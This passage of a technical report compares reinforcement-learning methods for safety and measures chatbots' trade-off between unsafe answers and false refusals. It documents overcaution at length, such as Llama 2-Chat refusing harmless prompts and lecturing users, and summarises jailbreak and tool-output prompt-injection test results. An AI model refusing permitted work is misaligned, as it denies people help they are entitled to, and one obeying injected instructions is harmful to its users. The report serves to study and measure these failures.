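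A condition worked better than a lower weight. When the policy got credit for length only if its answer was also correct, the 7B model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the general form that Liu and colleagues describe, the policy receives, in place of reward $r_k$,

$$\tilde r_k=\mathbf 1[r_l\ge t]\cdot r_k$$

where the factor $\mathbf 1[r_l\ge t]$ is 1 if another reward, $r_l$, reaches the threshold $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. With helpfulness as $r_k$ and safety as $r_l$, this resembles Llama 2's threshold, except that the safety score would be added to every answer's reward. An unsafe answer could then no longer outrank a safe but useless one on an untagged prompt, as it can under Llama 2's rule (own derivation, for scores from 0 to 1 with equal weights). The sudden jump at the threshold would remain.

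The experiments by Liu and colleagues include no safety reward. In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later say they used GDPO to train a chatbot with a reward of 1 for harmless answers and 0 for harmful ones. But their formula scales the summed reward, as ordinary GRPO does, so it's unclear which method they ran.

### When good performance outweighs a violation

GDPO gives safety equal weight but no priority. In the roast example, the harsh roast's advantage of −0.35 is only slightly worse than the plain refusal's −0.23, because its high helpfulness score makes up for most of its low safety score. Song and colleagues argue that a policy should not be able to make up for a serious safety failure by doing well at its task.

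Separate scaling also penalizes each violation less when violations are common, so a policy that is still mostly unsafe would get the weakest correction. In a group of ten answers where the safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a violation, a single violation gets a scaled safety reward of −3. If five answers are violations, each gets −1, and if nine are, each gets −0.33. If all ten are, the safety reward has no effect (own arithmetic).

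The alternative that Song and colleagues propose, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum. With $c_i=1$ for a conversation that contains a violation and $c_i=0$ for one that doesn't, the advantage at turn $t$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\mathbf 1[c_i=0]\,A^{\text{perf}}_{i,t}-\lambda c_i$$

A safe conversation keeps its performance advantage $A^{\text{perf}}$, while an unsafe one gets $-\lambda$ on every turn, however well it performed. They set the penalty size $\lambda$ to 16. By my calculation, their performance advantages can't fall below −5, so an unsafe conversation always gets the lowest advantage in its group.

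They tested this veto on a chatbot that talks to a simulated dementia patient. All the trained versions started from Qwen3.5-9B. Violations included permitting or endorsing something dangerous and coercing a patient whose distress was rising. A language model judged conversations from 200 scenarios not used in training. Care quality is scored from 0 to 1.

| Training | Conversations with a violation | Care quality |
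|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| PPO | 12.3% | 0.61 |
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

GDPO cut violations by about a third compared with GRPO, which is the most direct evidence here that separate scaling can improve safety. The veto reduced violations more, but by itself it made the policy slightly worse at care, which Song and colleagues attribute to greater caution. The full method also replaces standard scaling with ranks and adds rewards for changes in the patient's distress and resistance at each turn, and it did not make the policy worse at care.

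The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summed rewards. In the PPO version, a violation subtracted 5 points, while the three main performance scores could add up to 20. A larger penalty might have narrowed the gap. The patients were also simulated, so the violation rates need not match those in real care.

A veto would change the roast example too. Suppose it applied to answers with safety scores below 0.15, and the performance advantages came from T²-GRPO's ranks on helpfulness alone. The milder roast would get an advantage of 1, the refusals −0.33 and −1, and the harsh roast −16 (own calculation). Unlike Llama 2's rule, the veto leaves both refusals with negative advantages. But lowering the harsh roast's probability so strongly frees probability for all the other answers, including the refusals, so some drift towards caution is still possible.

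The veto needs a yes-or-no judgement of safety. Song and colleagues got it from a language model judge. A developer who used a safety reward model instead would need scores with a fixed boundary, which the auxiliary safety loss provides.

### Later ways of scaling a sum

Two later methods return to adding the rewards first and change only the number by which GRPO divides. DVAO came out in May 2026. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, present it as a weighted combination of separately scaled rewards, in which a reward that varies more within the group gets a higher weight. The weight of reward $k$ is

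$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

where $w_k$ is the developer's own weight and $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation in the group. Multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the scaling of that reward. What remains is the ordinary weighted sum minus its group average, divided by $\sum_l w_l\sigma_l$ (own derivation). CorrGRPO, from September 2026, starts from the same difference but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. In the formula by Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

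$$A=\frac{\sum_l\big(r_l-\text{mean}(r_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

where $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group.

Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO changes the sign of an answer's advantage or the order of the answers within a group, so safety scores that dominate the sum still dominate after scaling. In the roast example, both methods favour the plain refusal, as GRPO does on the sum, but the refusal's advantage is 0.70 under DVAO, 1.00 under GRPO and about 6.9 under CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO's divisor is small here because helpfulness and safety are almost perfectly opposed in this group, with a correlation of −0.96 (own calculation). The prompt would therefore have less weight in training under DVAO than under GRPO, and far more under CorrGRPO.

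DVAO has been tested on mathematics and tool use, but not on safety. Its developers' results also cast doubt on GDPO. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Rewards summed, then scaled | 39.0% | 96.4% |
| Rewards scaled, then summed | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
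| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

GDPO left the policy less accurate than before training, and an 8B model showed the same collapse. Scaling the rewards separately can't be the whole cause, since the version that did so without GDPO's final batch step matched the ordinary sum. The batch step may be part of the cause, but Liu and colleagues found that removing it sometimes made training fail. Differences in starting models or settings may also explain the conflicting results. GDPO's benefit evidently depends on the setup. In programming tests by Hu and colleagues, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three model sizes and led by 1.6 points at the largest.

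Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on whether policies could resist an attacker's instructions hidden in the outputs of software tools. They did not test it on harmful answers to users. The policy earned one point for completing the user's task and another for not doing what the attacker wanted. On InjecAgent, a benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded less often under CorrGRPO than under GRPO at all three model sizes. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell from 13.5% to 6.2%.

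On AgentDojo, the benchmark used for training, the gains were in usefulness. The 3B policy completed 84.4% of tasks under attack, compared with 66.9% under GRPO, but 1.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under GRPO. The 7B policy showed the same pattern, with smaller gains. Hu and colleagues consider this a better balance, and it may be for an office assistant. Under the rule that Song and colleagues defend, no number of completed tasks would make up for the extra successful attacks.

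## What has been measured of the trade-off

A chatbot can fail on safety by giving an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt or by refusing a prompt it should have answered, which is called a false refusal. The rate of one failure means little without the rate of the other, because a chatbot could avoid unsafe answers by refusing every prompt or avoid false refusals by answering every prompt.

A chatbot can also be safe and useless without refusing. When Meta had people rate answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, the rival open model Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat gave unsafe answers at similar rates (3.88% and 4.45%). But Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, and raters marked many of its answers as safe but unhelpful.

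Testing each chatbot once often doesn't settle which is better. Suppose chatbot A gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful prompts and refuses 10% of harmless borderline ones, while chatbot B's rates are 2% and 15%. B may come from a better training method, or its developer may have chosen a more cautious setting. To find out, a tester would run each method at several settings, for instance with different amounts of safety data, and plot the two rates against each other. If A's method can reach 2% unsafe answers while refusing only 12% of borderline prompts, it is the better method at that level of safety (own example).

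Refusing at random gives a minimum standard for such a curve. If a chatbot has an unsafe answer rate $u$ and a false refusal rate $f$, and its developer makes it refuse a random share $q$ of all prompts, the new rates are

$$u'=(1-q)\,u,\qquad f'=f+q\,(1-f)$$

Halving A's unsafe answers this way would raise its false refusals from 10% to 55% (own derivation). Safety training is worth having only if it achieves the same reduction with fewer false refusals.

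### Llama 2's own measurements

Touvron and colleagues came close to plotting a trade-off curve by varying the amount of safety data. They kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed and trained six versions of the chatbot with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 0.1 million safety samples. Even the last version had only one safety sample for every nine helpfulness samples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score on Meta's safety test set rose and the lowest scores gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score on the helpfulness test set stayed level, which they attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

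They then counted false refusals with a classifier trained to detect refusals. They left out refusals made for other good reasons, such as a chatbot saying it can't join a video call.

| Prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Highest false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness test set | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

Both rates rose with the amount of safety data. The borderline prompts were harmless requests containing alarming words, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet that one chatbot took for crack cocaine. Refusals of these prompts rose from 15% to 27%, which is about 25 more refusals and roughly three times the standard error of the difference (own arithmetic, treating the two results as independent). If the 15% belongs to the version with no safety data, more than half of the false refusals in the 27% result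 had a cause other than the safety data.

An average over all prompts would hide most of this. One refusal at a rate of 0.006% implies a helpfulness test set of around 16,000 prompts. Even with the most cautious version, adding the 210 borderline prompts to that set would give an overall false refusal rate of only about 0.4%. The average helpfulness score is even less sensitive. Suppose 1% of prompts are borderline, and a refusal lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.07. Refusing another 12% of the borderline prompts would lower the average by only 0.001 (own example and arithmetic).

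In a second experiment, Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the chatbot, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. The version trained with these prompts generally had higher safety scores on the safety test set, and fewer of its answers scored near zero. Its helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set showed no general decline. They published the comparison as a chart of individual scores, without averages or false refusal rates.

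In both experiments, the judges were Meta's own reward models, which may favour chatbots trained on their scores. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, and Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. A higher safety score can also reflect more caution rather than less harm, as it did on the dessert question.

Neither experiment tests the routing rule or the auxiliary safety loss. For the experiment with different amounts of safety data, Touvron and colleagues refer to their supervised fine-tuning procedure and describe two passes over the data. If they used only that procedure, no reward model scored the chatbot's answers during training, so there was no routing. The comparison of the two intermediate versions is closer to a test of routing, because a chatbot that never sees adversarial prompts presumably sees few safety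 tags. But adding those prompts changes both what the chatbot trains on and which reward model scores it, so either change could have caused the effect (own inference).

### Independent tests of Llama 2-Chat

Outside researchers soon found that Llama 2-Chat refused far too often. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with and without Meta's original system prompt, and Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, with and without a safety prompt. They read every answer themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the chatbot objects but also helps.

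| Chatbot | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, with system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat, without | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

(The last column is own subtraction.)

With the system prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully refused 60 more safe prompts but only four more unsafe ones (own arithmetic). Without it, the chatbot still never fully complied with an unsafe prompt. After an early version of these results and other criticism, Meta stopped recommending the system prompt as the default.

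GPT-4 refused fewer safe prompts than Llama 2-Chat did in either setup, and fully answered only one unsafe prompt. Safety therefore did not require all of Llama 2-Chat's false refusals, at least on prompts this easy.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models learned to react to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a chatbot might refuse to answer a question about killing time at an airport. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the training data. The auxiliary safety loss may teach the same habit, but the test can't separate its effect from the effects of the example answers or the comparisons.

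The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are identified. In one set of Llama 2-Chat answers to safe prompts, generated with the model's system prompt, people labelled 59.6% as full or partial refusals. For the same answers, the rate was 48.4% when refusals were identified by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and 36.0% when GPT-4 was the judge.

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models to reveal differences between them, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically built a much larger test of 80,000 prompts, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then had three other models vote on whether each result was safe. The hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts measures safety.

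With no system prompt, the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat refused 87.4%, 91.0% and 96.0% of the safe prompts in the hard subset, and the largest model refused the most. Llama-3-70B refused 37.7% and Llama-3.1-70B only 3.0%, although Cui and colleagues note that the newer Llama models also answered more of the harmful prompts. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false refusals fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between the first and last versions tested, but the last version refused only 62% of harmful prompts. Across all 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most developers had evidently improved on one measure by doing worse on the other.

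The hard subset exaggerates false refusals because it contains only prompts that models refused. The effect is strongest for the models used in the selection, so later models may score better partly because they were not used to select the prompts. Some prompts in the subset may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be. That would be some 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard subset (own arithmetic), and selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick out the harmful ones. A chatbot that answers nearly everything in the hard subset may therefore be answering some requests it should refuse.

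These tests give very different false refusal rates for Llama 2's chatbots: at most 0.05% on Meta's ordinary prompts, 14% on XSTest without a system prompt (full refusals only), up to 27% on Meta's borderline prompts and 96% on OR-Bench's hard subset for the largest model. The versions tested weren't identical, but the choice of prompts clearly matters most, so a false refusal rate means little unless the prompts are reported with it.

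### Current chatbots

Anthropic publishes tests of both kinds of failure in the system cards for its Claude models. In the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% of harmful requests. Figures for later models come from two secondary sources: *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, and *Section 8*, part of an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The unsafe rates below are this report's own calculation, 100% minus the harmless rate.

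| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

Only the last two rows are safe to compare, because Anthropic added a category for illegal drugs to the test before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had a twelfth of Opus 4.6's false refusals but three times its unsafe answers. That is 65 fewer false refusals per 10,000 harmless requests and 143 more unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful ones (own arithmetic). Opus 4.5 seems to have had more false refusals and fewer unsafe answers than Opus 4.1.

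Here too, the overall harmless rate fell by only 1.4 points, but almost all of Mythos Preview's loss in safety came from one category. According to *Section 8*, it failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal drugs, against under 5% for Opus 4.6.

Later cards describe a similar pattern in words. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports high rates of harmless answers, with false refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but Anthropic found that it answered harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. By contrast, in Anthropic's tests of requests about hacking made through its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

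Both kinds of failure are now rare on ordinary test prompts. A false refusal rate below 1% on sensitive subjects is much lower than Llama 2's 15% to 27% on borderline prompts, although the comparison is loose because the prompts differ. OpenAI's safe-completion training also produced a model that was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor, so a developer can sometimes improve both at once. But when one Claude model does better than another on one measure, it often does worse on the other. The old tests may also have become too easy. The LessWrong commentary describes the harmful-request test as saturated, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 adds experimental sets of harder requests, both harmful and harmless, which are better for measuring any remaining trade-off.

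### Reasoning models under attack

The trade-off is still easy to see in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* that elaborate attacks succeed against such models because too little of the models' reasoning is about safety. In their tests of a small Qwen model, safety made up a much larger share of the reasoning when the model refused a harmful prompt than when it complied.

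RAPO, short for Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, first fine-tunes the model to begin its reasoning with a paragraph about safety. It then trains the model with GRPO on the sum of two rewards:

$$A_p=R(s_p)+G(r_p),\qquad R\in\{-1,0,1\},\quad G\in\{-1,1\}$$

$R$ scores the safety paragraph $s_p$. The score is 1 if the paragraph is as thorough as the prompt requires, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it contains nothing about safety. $G$ scores the final answer $r_p$ on whether it firmly refuses, if the prompt is harmful, or deals with the request, if the prompt is harmless. This is routing by prompt, with two sets of instructions to a judge in place of two reward models. The judge is the untrained starting model.

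Wei and colleagues compared RAPO with five other methods. Intent-Aware and STAR-1 fine-tune on examples of safety reasoning, and IPO replaces reasoning steps that lead towards compliance. TARS uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and "GRPO" is training on $G$ alone. The table shows how often attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded and how many of XSTest's safe prompts the model answered. The DeepSeek model is small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

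| Training | Qwen-8B, attacks that worked | Qwen-8B, safe prompts answered | DeepSeek, attacks that worked | DeepSeek, safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 99.2% | 68.7% | 96.0% |
| Intent-Aware | 56.1% | 92.8% | 40.2% | 92.0% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| TARS | 35.3% | 92.0% | 44.6% | 92.4% |
| IPO | 16.9% | 89.6% | 18.2% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 38.5% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 95.2% |
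| RAPO | 7.4% | 90.4% | 5.6% | 93.6% |

RAPO blocked the most attacks on both models. On the DeepSeek model, it also answered more safe prompts than four of the five other methods, all but plain GRPO. On Qwen-8B, it answered more safe prompts than two of them, by less than a percentage point, which is well within the noise of a 250-prompt test. RAPO is also far better than refusing at random. To cut successful attacks on Qwen-8B to 7.4%, as RAPO did, a model refusing at random would have to refuse 88% of all prompts and would answer only about 12% of the safe ones (own arithmetic).

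Still, when Wei and colleagues trained three models for safety with six methods each, all 18 resulting versions answered fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the models they started from. Qwen-8B trained with RAPO answered 22 fewer of the 250 prompts (own arithmetic). They tested each method at only one setting, so the results don't show how the trade-off varies within a method, and a more cautious version of plain GRPO might have come closer to RAPO.

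The low attack rates may overstate RAPO's safety, because its training prompts came partly from WildTeaming, the research project that also produced WildJailbreak, so the test attacks may resemble the training ones. The rate of unsafe answers also depends on how hard the attacker tries, so no single rate describes a chatbot. RAPO did less well against attacks that adapt to the model. After RAPO training, the smaller Qwen model gave no harmful answers to JailbreakBench's plain requests, but two automated attackers that kept rewriting the same requests succeeded 17% and 19% of the time. Intent-Aware training did slightly better against the first attacker, at 14%.

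### What belongs to routing and the auxiliary loss

The clearest cause of false refusals in Llama 2-Chat is the system prompt, not the reward models. On XSTest, removing the system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14% without changing the trained model. That leaves 14 points to be explained by training as a whole, including the safety data, the example answers, context distillation, the safety reward model and the routing rule. This split is not exact, because a model trained differently might have reacted less strongly to the same system prompt.

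Context distillation probably contributed somewhat to false refusals. Under a safety instruction, the chatbot answered "Why do people think I like fried chicken?" with a lecture about racial assumptions. Touvron and colleagues warn that using the technique on helpful prompts leads to more false refusals, but they give no rate. The safety model selected which of the new answers to keep, so its flaws could have caused false refusals this way even without routing.

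The auxiliary loss improved the safety model's recall, but its effect on a chatbot's unsafe answers and false refusals is unknown. The closest controlled comparisons suggest that routing has small effects. TARS did about as well with one reward model for all prompts as with separate rewards, and OpenAI's chatbot refused slightly more when its rewards on safety-related prompts left out helpfulness.

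RAPO's results don't isolate routing either, because RAPO, TARS and plain GRPO all judge harmful prompts by one standard and harmless prompts by another. On the smaller Qwen model, the first stage, fine-tuning on examples, cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.9% to 36.1%, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 15.8%. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 63% of the improvement (own arithmetic). Wei and colleagues also removed each reward and each kind of training prompt in turn, but the only measure of usefulness they reported was a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They reported no XSTest results for these versions, so the results don't show which part of RAPO made the model refuse safe prompts.

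Attribution is even harder for commercial models, because some of their measured safety comes from the system prompt rather than from training. Anthropic found that the claude.ai system prompt made both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 better at handling harmful requests. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the card for that model and Mythos 5, Anthropic also changed the system prompt to address most of a decline in how the models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and planned to fix the training later. Its card for Opus 5 describes the later stages of training only as "rigorous" and aimed at the values in a written constitution. That isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic used a routing rule or an auxiliary safety loss, so the low false refusal rates of its current models are no evidence for or against either.
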